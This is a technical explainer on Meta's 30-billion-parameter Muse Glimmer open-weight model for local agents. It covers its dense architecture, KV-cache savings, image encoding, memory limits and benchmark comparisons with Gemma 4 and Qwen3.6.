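# Muse Glimmer: how Meta's 30-billion-parameter local agent model is built and how well it works

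## What Muse Glimmer is and what a local agent needs

Muse Glimmer is an open-weight language model that Meta released on 10 August 2026. It has about 30 billion parameters, takes text and images as input and produces text. Meta designed it for agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, reading files, running commands or sending messages. Most agents send every step to a model in a data centre. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on the user's PC or Mac, and Meta's main claim is that it does agent work better than other models of its size.

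*Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the usual reasons for wanting a local model. A cloud model needs a connection, and the user has to trust the company whose server receives the prompt and its data. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026), the launch post from the site that hosts the model's files, adds that a local model costs less. A local agent still passes data to outside services when it searches the web or sends an email.

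### The release

Muse Glimmer is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka described it as Meta's first open-weight language model since Llama, the company's earlier series. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the files as long as they keep the legal notices. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Willison (2026) called this an improvement on the licences Meta wrote for Llama.

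Meta published the model in several forms. The full-precision weights are for research and further training. The compressed files are for everyday use in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists these files with their sizes.

| File | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weights | about 59 GB with the image encoder | Research and further training |
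| 17 GB build | 16.8 GB | Compressed text model for 24 GB of memory |
| Dynamic build | 19.7 GB | Compressed text model of higher quality, for 32 GB |
| Image encoder, compressed | 1.4 GB | Turns pictures into input for the text model |
| Drafter, compressed | 1.6 GB | Optional small model that speeds up writing |

Ready-made builds are also available for ExecuTorch, a system for running models on local devices. The released files do not include the training data, so outsiders can run and modify Muse Glimmer but cannot repeat its training.

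A technical report, the Muse Glimmer team's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), followed ten weeks after the release. Meta announced it on 19 October, and the preprint is dated 26 October. Most public knowledge of how Meta built the model comes from this report, written by the people who built the model.

### How the model writes, and who taught it

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is usually a word or part of one, and Muse Glimmer has a fixed vocabulary of 202,048 of them, including 2,048 special tokens for purposes such as marking the end of a message. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

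p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Meta recommends restricting the draw to the 64 likeliest tokens, and within those to the smallest group that holds 95% of the probability. This keeps some variety and cuts off the many unlikely continuations. Without a drafter, a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs of the network.

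The parameters are the numbers the network uses to compute the scores from the text, and training adjusts them. In ordinary pre-training, they are adjusted to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a web page or a piece of code. Meta trained Muse Glimmer mostly by distillation instead. A larger model, the teacher, computes its own probabilities for the next token, and the smaller one, the student, learns to reproduce them. For a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is", a web page supplies only one continuation, while the teacher supplies probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and other, less likely words, so the student has more to learn from at each position.

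The teacher is Muse Spark, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented on 8 April 2026 as a reasoning model that handles images and uses tools. When Muse Glimmer came out, Muse Spark's weights were closed, and Raschka pointed out that outsiders could use the model only through Meta's API. In August, Meta promised to open the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released them on 15 October with extra safety training and under its own Muse Model License, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) notes of the license.

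### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the agent harness, turns it into an agent. Meta names two harnesses that work with Muse Glimmer, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The harness first places a list of tools in the model's input, with each tool's name, description and the details that a call must include. Every message that Muse Glimmer then writes is addressed to the model itself, one of the tools, or the user.

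A training example in *Muse Glimmer 30B* shows the loop at about its shortest:

1. The user asks for a summary of the weather at their location.
2. The model writes a note to itself: it will look up the location and call the weather tool.
3. It writes a message to the weather tool, with London as the place.
4. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, 59°F among other data, to the text. Markers around the result label it as untrusted outside content.
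5. The model, whose input now includes the result, writes its answer to the user, and this ends the turn.

The model acts only by writing requests in an agreed format, which the harness carries out. The Muse Glimmer team traces this pattern of alternating between reasoning and acting to ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues published in 2023.

Real harnesses offer many more tools. The sample OpenClaw prompt in the report's appendix lists tools for file editing, running commands, web browsing, scheduling jobs and messaging. It also includes an instruction to search saved notes before answering questions about earlier work. The model needs these notes because it retains nothing between sessions unless the harness puts it back into the text. It also needs search because its training data end on 4 January 2026, so any later information has to come through a tool.

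Agent work makes different demands from chat. According to NVIDIA, which makes graphics cards that run the model, developers tune ordinary chat models for single exchanges and a quick start to each reply. An agent may repeat the loop many times. One test Meta reports allows 250 turns per task, and another allows 200 steps.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it will finish a 20-step job about two times in three and a 100-step job about one time in eight. Real steps are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. A local agent therefore needs a model that writes tool calls in exactly the right format and responds to a failed call by trying something else. The model must also handle long inputs, since every call and result stays in its input for the following steps.

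### Why memory sets the limit

Full-precision weights are normally stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Muse Glimmer's text model has 25.16 billion weights in its main layers and another 2.68 billion that convert tokens into numbers and back. At two bytes each, they take up 55.7 GB, the figure given in *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The image encoder has 1.8 billion weights and adds about 3.6 GB. The consumer graphics cards Meta targets hold 24 or 32 GB, and the Muse Glimmer team treats 32 GB as the practical limit for consumer hardware. The full-precision model is roughly twice that limit, so Meta shrinks it by storing most weights in about four to six bits each.

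Part of the model can be kept outside the graphics card's memory, but it then runs slowly. Muse Glimmer is a dense model, so it uses all its weights for every token. For each token it writes, the chip has to read the whole text model from memory, which is nearly 17 GB even in the smaller compressed build. A PC's graphics card has its own fast memory, separate from the processor's main memory. Weights that don't fit on the card stay in main memory, and the computer has to either work with them there or repeatedly move them across a much slower connection.

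On a Mac with Apple's own chips, the processor and the graphics unit share one pool of memory, so the graphics unit can use far more than a consumer card holds. On the largest desktop Macs it can use up to 512 GB, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and Meta runs the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on two of these machines together. But the operating system and every open program also use this memory. Meta's targets of 24 and 32 GB refer to memory that is free for the model, and a Mac with 32 GB in total has less than 32 GB free.

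Shared memory also tends to be slower than the memory on a good graphics card. Those large Macs read 1.2 terabytes per second, so one pass through the 17 GB build takes 14 milliseconds, which caps the speed at about 70 tokens per second without a drafter. Laptops are slower still. In Meta's measurements without the drafter, the 17 GB build generated tokens nearly three times as fast on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's 32 GB consumer card, as on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip.

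Besides the weights, the model needs memory for the KV cache, where it stores intermediate results (keys and values) for earlier tokens. The cache grows with the session. On its model card, Meta puts total memory use at about 20 GB for the 17 GB build with image encoder and drafter, and at about 23 GB for the dynamic build. These totals look optimistic for agents because they exceed the combined size of the files by less than 1 GB, which is enough for a short session but not for the longest ones. The dynamic build with all its parts would just about load on a 24 GB card, leaving very little memory for the cache to grow.

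The model can run out of context without the user noticing. The llama.cpp server divides the context length among simultaneous requests. Meta's sample command sets a context of 131,072 tokens and allows four simultaneous requests, so each request gets only 32,768. Meta warns that if the model is still thinking when it reaches that limit, the user gets neither an answer nor an error message. Someone testing the model this way will count the missing answer as wrong and may never learn the cause.

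### The models Meta compares it with

Meta compares Muse Glimmer mainly with two other models that fit into the same memory. Gemma 4 31B is the largest dense model in Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 4 family, which starts at 2.3 billion parameters. To make the family suitable for small devices, Google DeepMind accounted for later compression during training and reduced the size of the KV cache.

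Qwen3.6-27B, made by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is also a dense open-weight model. The team advertised it mainly for programming, with "flagship-level coding" in the title of its release post (cited in *ASTERISM*, 2026).

Both are natural rivals because, like Muse Glimmer, they are dense models of about the same size. Their one advantage on paper is that each can take in about twice as much text at once as the 131,072 tokens Meta trained Muse Glimmer to handle. Raschka considers Muse Glimmer's length reasonable but perhaps a little short for use with agent harnesses.

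## The network: why it is dense and how it saves memory in long sessions

Muse Glimmer's text model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. The software looks up each token in a table and gets a list of 6,656 numbers, which passes through 52 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list. After the last layer, a matrix turns the list into a logit for each possible next token.

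Most of the network's design is conventional, and Raschka considers Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B its closest relatives. The two choices that matter most for a local agent are that Meta made the network dense, although most very large language models are now mixtures of experts, and gave it a much smaller KV cache than either Gemma model has.

### One layer, step by step

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token by itself.

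Attention begins by multiplying the token's 6,656 numbers by matrices of weights. This produces 32 queries, 2 keys and 2 values, each a list of 128 numbers. Roughly, a query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the current token, a key encodes what kind a token contains, and a value is the information itself. Each query belongs to one of 32 attention heads, which run in parallel. A head compares its query q with the key k_j of every token j within its reach and computes a score:

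s_j = c × (q · k_j) / √128

Here q · k_j is the dot product, which is the sum of the two lists' number-by-number products, and c is a fixed scale factor. The softmax formula turns the scores into weights a_j that add up to one. The head then returns the weighted average of the values, Σ_j a_j v_j.

The network rescales every query and key to the same length before comparing them, which keeps the scores stable, as Hugging Face explains. Because each list has 128 numbers, the dot product after rescaling cannot exceed 128, so no score can exceed about 11.3 times c.

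Because the weights add up to one, a head returns an average even when no earlier token is relevant. The gate lets the network discard that average. Another matrix computes a gate number for each of the 4,096 numbers the 32 heads return, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), squeezes it between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each result by its gate number, so a gate number near zero almost entirely removes the result. The gate comes before the attention part's last matrix, according to OpensourceWTF's *Muse Glimmer 30B MLX q4*, a conversion of the model for Apple chips. That matrix turns the 4,096 gated numbers back into 6,656, which the layer adds to the token's list.

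The feed-forward network is of a type known as SwiGLU. It expands the token's list to 19,968 numbers, three times its length, and shrinks it again:

FFN(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) × (W_up x)], where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Two matrices, W_gate and W_up, each expand the list. The layer applies SiLU to the first expanded list, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. It then multiplies each number in the second list by the matching number in the first. W_down brings the product back to 6,656 numbers, and the layer adds these to the list too. According to *muse glimmer*, in the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models on servers, the network normalizes the numbers before and after each of the two parts.

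### Where the 30 billion parameters are

The size of each matrix follows from these dimensions.

| Part of one layer | Dimensions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 6,656 × 4,096 | 27.3 million |
| Keys and values | 2 × 6,656 × 256 | 3.4 million |
| Gate | 6,656 × 4,096 | 27.3 million |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 6,656 | 27.3 million |
| Feed-forward network | 3 × 6,656 × 19,968 | 398.7 million |
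| Whole layer | | 483.9 million |

Fifty-two such layers have 25.16 billion weights, the total that Meta publishes. Meta's list of dimensions does not give the size of the gate, but the layers match that total only if every number that a head returns has its own gate. vLLM describes the gate as "per-head", which could mean a single number for each of the 32 heads, but then the layers would have only about 23.8 billion weights.

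The input table and the output matrix each have 202,048 × 6,656 weights, or 1.34 billion. These and the image encoder's 1.8 billion weights bring the total to about 29.6 billion.

The feed-forward networks hold 82% of each layer's weights. They are also the part that a mixture of experts would replace.

### The experiment behind the dense design

In a mixture of experts, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. All the experts have to be in memory because the router may select different ones for the next token. But the chip only has to read and use the selected ones, so each token takes less computation.

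Before choosing between the two designs, Meta trained three series of progressively larger models, which *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls ladders: one dense, one with an eighth of the experts active for each token and one with a sixteenth. It chose the final size for each design so that the finished model would fit into 32 GB. The team measured quality in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so a lower number is better. It then fitted a curve for each design that relates bits per byte to hours of GPU time.

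The dense ladder used 550 training tokens per parameter, the 1:8 mixture 2,800 and the 1:16 mixture 6,000. The mixtures used more because they do less computation per token, so the same GPU time covers more text. All three ratios are far beyond the point where a larger model trained on less text would have made better use of the same computation. Developers of local models deliberately train this way because memory limits the model's size but not how long they can train it.

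One of the main findings of *Muse Glimmer 30B* is that the dense design was 2 to 2.5 times as efficient, reaching the same quality with 40 to 50% of the training compute.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, partly because the GPU hours are estimates that depend on how fully each finished model would use Meta's chips. Mixtures are harder to run efficiently, so a company with better software for them might find a smaller gap. Meta also didn't test any mixture with more than an eighth of its experts active. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how well it uses tools.

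The direction of the result does fit earlier work by others. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 dense and mixture models and fitted a formula for the loss L, the error in predicting text:

L = a Ê^δ N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b Ê^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of parameters active for each token, D is the number of training tokens, Ê is an adjusted count of the experts, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With total memory fixed, a mixture-of-experts model has a smaller N than a dense model, but it can train on more tokens with the same amount of compute.

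The better design therefore depends on the training budget. The mixture does better in short training runs, where the main limit is too little text, because its D is larger. As training gets longer, both designs process plenty of text and the dense model's larger N matters more. For 24 GB of memory, Ludziejewski and colleagues' formula predicts that 16 experts are best at 10^21 operations, 4 at 10^22, and a dense model from 10^23 onward. For 80 GB, a dense model becomes best at 10^24.

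Muse Glimmer is on the dense side of these limits. If Meta used the ladder's 550 tokens per parameter, it trained the 27.8-billion-parameter text model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.5 × 10^24 operations. At 16 bits per weight, which Ludziejewski and colleagues assume, the model's size is between their 24 GB and 80 GB cases, and the formula predicts that a dense model is better in both. This prediction extrapolates far beyond their largest model, which had 5 billion parameters, but it came from outside Meta and was published more than a year before Muse Glimmer.

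The formula also helps to explain why another team at Meta reached the opposite conclusion. In *MobileMoE*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed models for phones, with 1.3 to 5.3 billion total parameters and at most 0.9 billion active. They found that mixtures had a lower loss than dense models at equal memory, and that 4 to 8 experts were the best practical choice. The two results are compatible because they fitted their own formula for a training budget of 5 × 10^20 operations, thousands of times less than Muse Glimmer's probable budget.

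How much of its network a mixture uses for each token depends on more than the ratio of active experts, because every token also goes through attention. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the active share of the weights:

active share ≈ (4 + 3m/s) / (4 + 3m)

Here m is the combined width of all experts, in multiples of the hidden dimension, and s is the ratio of total experts to active experts. With one expert in eight active, the active share is 25% if m is 8 and 16% if m is 32. Adding experts at a fixed total size therefore shrinks the active part of the model, and the paper finds that this hurts performance.

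Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison of two finished models of similar size: Gemma 4 31B, which is dense, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture with 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters active. On the competition mathematics of AIME 2026, the dense model scores 89.2 and the mixture 88.3. The dense model leads by 36 to 14 on Terminal Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and by 66.4 to 44.1 in retrieving passages from 128,000 tokens of text. In simulated customer service, the two are within about a point of each other on airline and retail cases, but the dense model leads by 69.3 to 43.0 on telecom cases.

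The mixture-of-experts model has a sixth fewer parameters, so the comparison slightly favors the dense model. Still, the dense model's largest leads are mostly on the long or complicated tasks that Meta built Muse Glimmer for.

### What a mixture would have gained

Meta's comparison measures quality for a given training budget. Someone who runs the finished model doesn't pay for its training and also cares about speed, where a mixture has a large advantage. In compressed form, Gemma 4 31B takes up 19.2 GB, and the chip reads practically all of it for every token. The mixture takes up 16.2 GB, but the chip needs to read only 2.8 GB of it per token.

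Real speed-ups are smaller than that ratio suggests but still large. *Libtt* (2026), a paper about software for Tenstorrent chips, reports speeds for two older Qwen models of nearly the same size, both with 8-bit weights. The dense Qwen3-32B generated 22.6 tokens per second on the smaller of two hardware configurations and 38.8 on the larger. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, generated 87.0 and 97.4 on the same configurations.

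Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, tested a small mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Pro, it wrote 114.5 tokens per second, about 10% fewer than a dense model with 1 billion parameters and nearly twice as many as a dense model with 2 billion. On a small developer board with 8 GB of memory, it was 31% slower than the 1-billion model and used all the memory. The study did not include a dense model of about 7 billion parameters, the closest parallel to Meta's choice, but the laptop result suggests that the mixture-of-experts model would have been much faster than such a model.

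A mixture-of-experts model can save an agent considerable time. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared how well local models reproduced known software security flaws, using dense Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and mixtures with 35 billion, of which 3 billion were active. On the tasks that separated the models, each design succeeded in 1 of 12 runs in the Qwen 3.5 generation and 4 of 12 in Qwen 3.6. In the newer generation, the median run took 619 seconds with the mixture and 4,492 seconds with the dense model, about seven times as long. Twelve runs are too few to establish that the designs are equally capable, and the mixture needs about 30% more memory for its weights, but the time saved matters when a person is waiting for the result.

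The better design depends on the machine. A dense model gives better answers for each gigabyte it occupies, which suits the small, fast memory of a graphics card. On a Mac, which has more memory but slower, a somewhat larger mixture-of-experts model could be the better choice. Meta built a single model for both kinds of machine and relies on its drafter to recover some of the speed that the dense design loses. If a model has to fit into 24 or 32 GB, the dense design seems to me a well-supported way to get the best answers. The case for it is much weaker for users who would accept slightly worse answers if they arrived several times sooner.

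### Sharing keys and limiting the view

Muse Glimmer reduces the size of its KV cache by limiting both how many keys and values its layers produce per token and how many tokens they keep them for.

In the original form of attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Muse Glimmer uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share them. It has 32 query heads but only 2 key-value heads, so each set of keys and values serves 16 query heads, and the cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be without sharing. Raschka calls this ratio very extreme. Gemma 4 31B also has 32 query heads, but it has 16 key-value heads in some layers and 4 in the others. The risk of so much sharing is that 16 query heads have to pick out different information using the same keys.

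The second way the network saves memory is with a sliding window. In three of every four layers, attention is local and reaches back only 2,048 tokens. The fourth layer is global and covers the whole session. This pattern repeats 13 times, giving 39 local layers and 13 global ones. One table in *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists the pattern as two local layers and one global layer, but this must be an error. The paper's text, Meta's model card and Hugging Face all give three local layers, and the network's 52 layers can't be divided evenly into groups of three.

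If an agent needs a line from a file it read 60,000 tokens ago, the local layers can't reach the file, so the information has to come through one of the 13 global layers. Once a global layer has added it to the current token's list of numbers, the local layers can work with it and pass it on to nearby tokens. At the full length of 131,072 tokens, a local layer makes only one comparison for every 64 that a global layer makes.

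### Why only the local layers encode position

The attention formula contains nothing about word order. If the scores depended only on the content of queries and keys, a head could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" by position. Muse Glimmer's local layers solve this with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, like coordinates on a plane, and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For pair i (counted from 0) at position p, the angle is

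p × 500,000^(−2i/128)

When a head compares a query at position p with a key at position r, the rotations affect the result only through the distance p − r. The first pairs turn quickly, so they are sensitive to small differences in distance, and the last pairs turn very slowly.

RoPE can cause trouble when a session is longer than the texts used in training, because the model then has to process distances between tokens that did not occur in training. This can't happen in the local layers, where no distance exceeds the window, or in the global layers, which don't encode positions at all. The global layers get information about token order indirectly, from the numbers the local layers have computed for each token. The Muse Glimmer team says that this makes the model "extendable" to longer inputs. That is a reasonable expectation, but a global layer still has to pick the right tokens from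 a larger set, and Meta's training covered inputs only up to 131,072 tokens.

### The KV cache in gigabytes

For each token, a layer stores a key and a value for each of its 2 key-value heads. With 128 numbers in each and 2 bytes per number, that comes to 2 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 bytes. At 131,072 tokens, the calculation is:

- **Global layers:** 13 × 131,072 × 1,024 bytes = 1.74 GB
- **Local layers:** 39 × 2,048 × 1,024 bytes = 0.08 GB

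The total is about 1.8 GB. It would be 7.0 GB if all 52 layers were global, and about 112 GB if each query head also had its own keys and values.

Raschka found that the cache takes 52 KiB (units of 1,024 bytes) per token in Muse Glimmer, 64 KiB in Qwen3.6-27B and 840 KiB in Gemma 4 31B. These figures include every layer that has a cache, so they are misleading for long sessions, because the local layers' cache stops growing once a session is longer than their windows. After that point, Muse Glimmer adds only 13 KiB per token, from its global layers.

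*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B has 10 global layers and 50 sliding-window layers that cover the last 1,024 tokens. Its global keys and values are large, so its cache grows by 80 KiB per token in current server software. Qwen3.6-27B has no sliding windows. Of its 64 layers, 48 condense the earlier text into a fixed-size summary and 16 use full attention, with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers each, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF*. Those 16 layers add 64 KiB per token. Measured by cache growth per token, Muse Glimmer's advantage over Gemma falls from about 16 times to 6 times, but its advantage over Qwen rises from almost nothing to 5 times.

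The same arithmetic gives the size of the cache at 16 bits per number:

| Session length in tokens | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.5 GB | 2.1 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 65,536 | 1.0 GB | 4.3 GB | 6.2 GB |
| 131,072 | 1.8 GB | 8.6 GB | 11.6 GB |

The Qwen column leaves out the fixed summary, which is small. The first two Gemma entries agree with the 3.29 and 5.79 GiB that Bainsla measured on a server (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB).

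All these figures are minimums for a single session in progress. In the server program that Bainsla used, Gemma's cache was nearly twice as large while it read a 32,000-token prompt as it was afterwards. In its model card, Meta suggests a setting that runs four full-length sessions at once and says this takes "a few GB, not tens". The arithmetic above gives 7.3 GB, which would not fit on a 24 GB card beside the 17 GB build.

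### The variants Meta dropped

Meta also tried to shrink the cache of the global layers by testing a simplified form of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. In this form, the layer stores one list of numbers per head in place of a separate key and value. One variant kept the same number of heads, which halved the cache. The other doubled the number of heads and kept the cache the same size.

Both variants did worse than grouped-query attention on long-input tests such as RULER, which measures how well a model finds and combines information in long texts. Meta gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. The potential memory savings were small, since halving the global layers' cache would have saved only 0.9 GB at full length.

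Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in Gemma 4, whose global layers reuse their keys as values. In principle, this cuts those layers' cache by up to 37.5%, a saving that matters more in Gemma 4 because the cache is so much larger. But users may not get the saving, because Bainsla checked several open server programs and found that they still store keys and values in full.

### Context length

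Both rivals have a context length of 262,144 tokens, twice Muse Glimmer's, and Qwen's makers say users can extend its context to about a million.

The rivals can't always use that length on the machines Meta has in mind. Gemma's compressed weights leave 12.8 GB free on a 32 GB card, enough for a session of about 146,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache. A 24 GB card has room for about 48,000. These estimates leave out images, a drafter and working memory, so the real limits are lower. Storing the cache in 8 bits would roughly double both lengths but could reduce accuracy.

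Muse Glimmer's 17 GB build leaves about 7 GB free on the smaller, 24 GB card, and a full-length session needs less than 2 GB of that. Its input length is therefore limited by its training, whereas Gemma runs out of memory on such a card before reaching its full context. This lets Muse Glimmer take longer inputs than Gemma on 24 GB, although its advertised context is only half as long. On a machine with much more memory, its rivals can take longer inputs.

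## How it reads images

The text model can process only lists of 6,656 numbers, one list per token, so a second network, the Perception Encoder, converts each image into such lists. A session can contain several images, placed anywhere between pieces of text in the model's context. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the user sends a photo of a city and asks what to wear there, and the model is supposed to recognize the city and call a weather tool.

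### From pixels to tokens

*Muse Glimmer 30B* and Hugging Face describe the conversion, which has six steps:

1. The software resizes the image to fit a grid of cells, each 28 by 28 pixels, and keeps its proportions.
2. It cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A matrix turns the colour values of each patch into a list of 1,536 numbers.
3. It adds numbers that encode the patch's place in the image. These come from a learned table, and the software interpolates between the table's entries to suit the size of the image.
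4. The lists pass through the encoder's 50 layers. Three layers in a row compare a patch only with others in the same window, and the next layer compares it with the whole image.
5. The software merges each group of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches by joining their four lists end to end, which gives one list of 6,144 numbers.
6. A small two-layer network and a final matrix convert this list to the 6,656 numbers that the text model expects, and a normalization step brings all the lists to the same scale.

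The merging in step 5 cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. Joining the four lists discards no information by itself, but the text model now has only one token for each area of 28 by 28 pixels.

Muse Glimmer resizes each image and processes it as a single piece, while some other models cut a large image into tiles and add a small copy of the whole picture for orientation. Muse Glimmer therefore needs no extra tokens for a copy, and no word or table row gets split between tiles. However, it has to shrink very large images.

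### How much context an image uses

An image of 448 by 448 pixels has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which become 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. For other sizes, dividing the number of pixels by 784, the area of one 28-by-28 cell, gives a good estimate of the token count. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels therefore takes about 2,600 tokens. The exact number is 2,584 if the software rounds the sides down to 68 by 38 cells, or 2,691 if it rounds them up to 69 by 39.

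Meta limits each image to 4,096 tokens, or about 3.2 million pixels. Anything larger has to shrink to fit, as these estimates show:

| Image | Tokens at full size | Tokens after the limit | Loss of width and height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 × 448 picture | 256 | 256 | none |
| 1920 × 1080 screenshot | about 2,600 | about 2,600 | none |
| 2560 × 1440 screenshot | about 4,700 | up to 4,096 | 7% |
| 3840 × 2160 (4K) screenshot | about 10,600 | up to 4,096 | 38% |
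| A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch | about 11,100 | up to 4,096 | 39% |

The scanned page ends up at about 180 dots per inch, which is enough for ordinary print but may be too little for footnotes. On the 4K screen, each token covers about 45 by 45 original pixels, so a small icon fills only part of a token.

In Meta's computer-use test, the model gets 1920 by 1080 screenshots and can take up to 200 steps. Two hundred screenshots would need over 500,000 tokens, four times the length Meta trained the model for, so the harness keeps only the latest 19. These take about 50,000 tokens, or 38% of the 131,072 available, and add only about 0.7 GB of memory because the KV cache is small. The agent loses any information from earlier screenshots that it didn't write down.

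The sample server command on Meta's model card leaves each request 32,768 tokens. Only 12 screenshots would fit in that space, with little room left for instructions, tool calls or thinking.

One screenshot is also longer than the 2,048-token window of the text model's local layers. When the model starts its reply, those layers can reach only about the last three quarters of the newest screenshot, and the model has to get the rest through its global layers. This is less of a problem because the encoder has already compared all parts of the image with each other.

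### A large encoder that did not learn

Meta developed the Perception Encoder before Muse Glimmer, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* cites a 2025 paper on it by Bolya and colleagues. The encoder's 1.8 billion weights stayed frozen throughout Muse Glimmer's training, so the rest of the network had to learn to interpret the encoder's output as it was.

Freezing saves computation and keeps training that is mostly about text from overwriting what the encoder has learned. But it also prevents the encoder from improving. If the encoder's output does not distinguish two similar characters in small print, the text model cannot recover the difference, however much it learned from Muse Spark. Meta does not report a comparison with an encoder that continued to learn, so it is unknown how freezing affects accuracy.

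The encoder makes up about 6% of Muse Glimmer's weights. Hugging Face calls it "sizable" and contrasts it with the relatively small encoders of other models that read images. GLM-OCR, a model specialized for reading documents, has a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder, according to Roboflow's *GLM-OCR vs Muse Glimmer 30B*. Muse Glimmer's is more than four times as large.

### Video without sound

Muse Glimmer can take a video as a series of frames, but its developers concentrated on text mixed with one or more images and did not optimize it for video.

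Hugging Face's software takes about two frames per second from videos up to 48 seconds long. For longer videos, it takes the maximum of 96 frames, spread evenly. In a ten-minute video, the frames are more than six seconds apart, so the model can easily miss a short event. The software writes a timestamp before each frame, which lets the model work out when something happened.

If each frame takes as many tokens as a separate picture, 96 frames of 448 by 448 pixels need about 24,600 tokens. At 1920 by 1080, they would need about 250,000, nearly twice the model's context, so a long clip has to be in low resolution. The model gets no audio, so it needs subtitles in the picture or a transcript from another program to answer questions about what people say in a video.

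### Meta's four image benchmarks

Meta compared Muse Glimmer with its two main rivals on four image tests:

| Test | Task | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about charts in scientific papers | 78.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| ScreenSpot Pro | Finding a described element in a screenshot | 75.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| OmniDocBench v1.5 | Converting document pages to text | 75.8 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
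| MMMU-Pro | College-level questions with images | 74 | 73 | 75 |

Muse Glimmer is narrowly first of the three models on charts, and Qwen is first on the other three tests, but most of the gaps are too small to mean much. For a test with n questions and a success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 points for CharXiv's 1,000 questions. The three models' scores on that test span only 1.1 points, and Qwen's makers reported its score themselves. The only gap of more than two points is on OmniDocBench, where Gemma trails the other two.

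Meta ran all three models itself on ScreenSpot Pro and OmniDocBench, under conditions that affect what the scores mean. ScreenSpot Pro consists of 1,581 high-resolution screenshots of professional software, and an answer is correct if the chosen point lies inside the right element. Meta gave the model a zoom tool. The model first picks a point on the full screenshot, the tool shows an enlarged section around it with a grid, and the model picks again. This can repeat for up to ten rounds, with up to three restarts if the model does not find the element in the section.

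The tool makes up for the detail lost when a large screenshot shrinks to 4,096 tokens. The 75.4 therefore measures the model and the tool together, and an agent without such a tool will probably click less accurately on a large screen. On the older ScreenSpot v2, which uses lower-resolution images, Muse Glimmer scored 93.3 without any tool.

Meta changed how OmniDocBench is scored. The original protocol grades text, tables and formulas separately, with a special measure for formulas. Meta counted formulas as text and graded them by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's output into the reference. This can penalize a correct formula, because the same formula can often be written in code in several ways. Meta also matched pieces of the output to pieces of the reference page with a simpler method than the newest official version uses. The three scores in the table can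 be compared with each other, but not with OmniDocBench scores from elsewhere.

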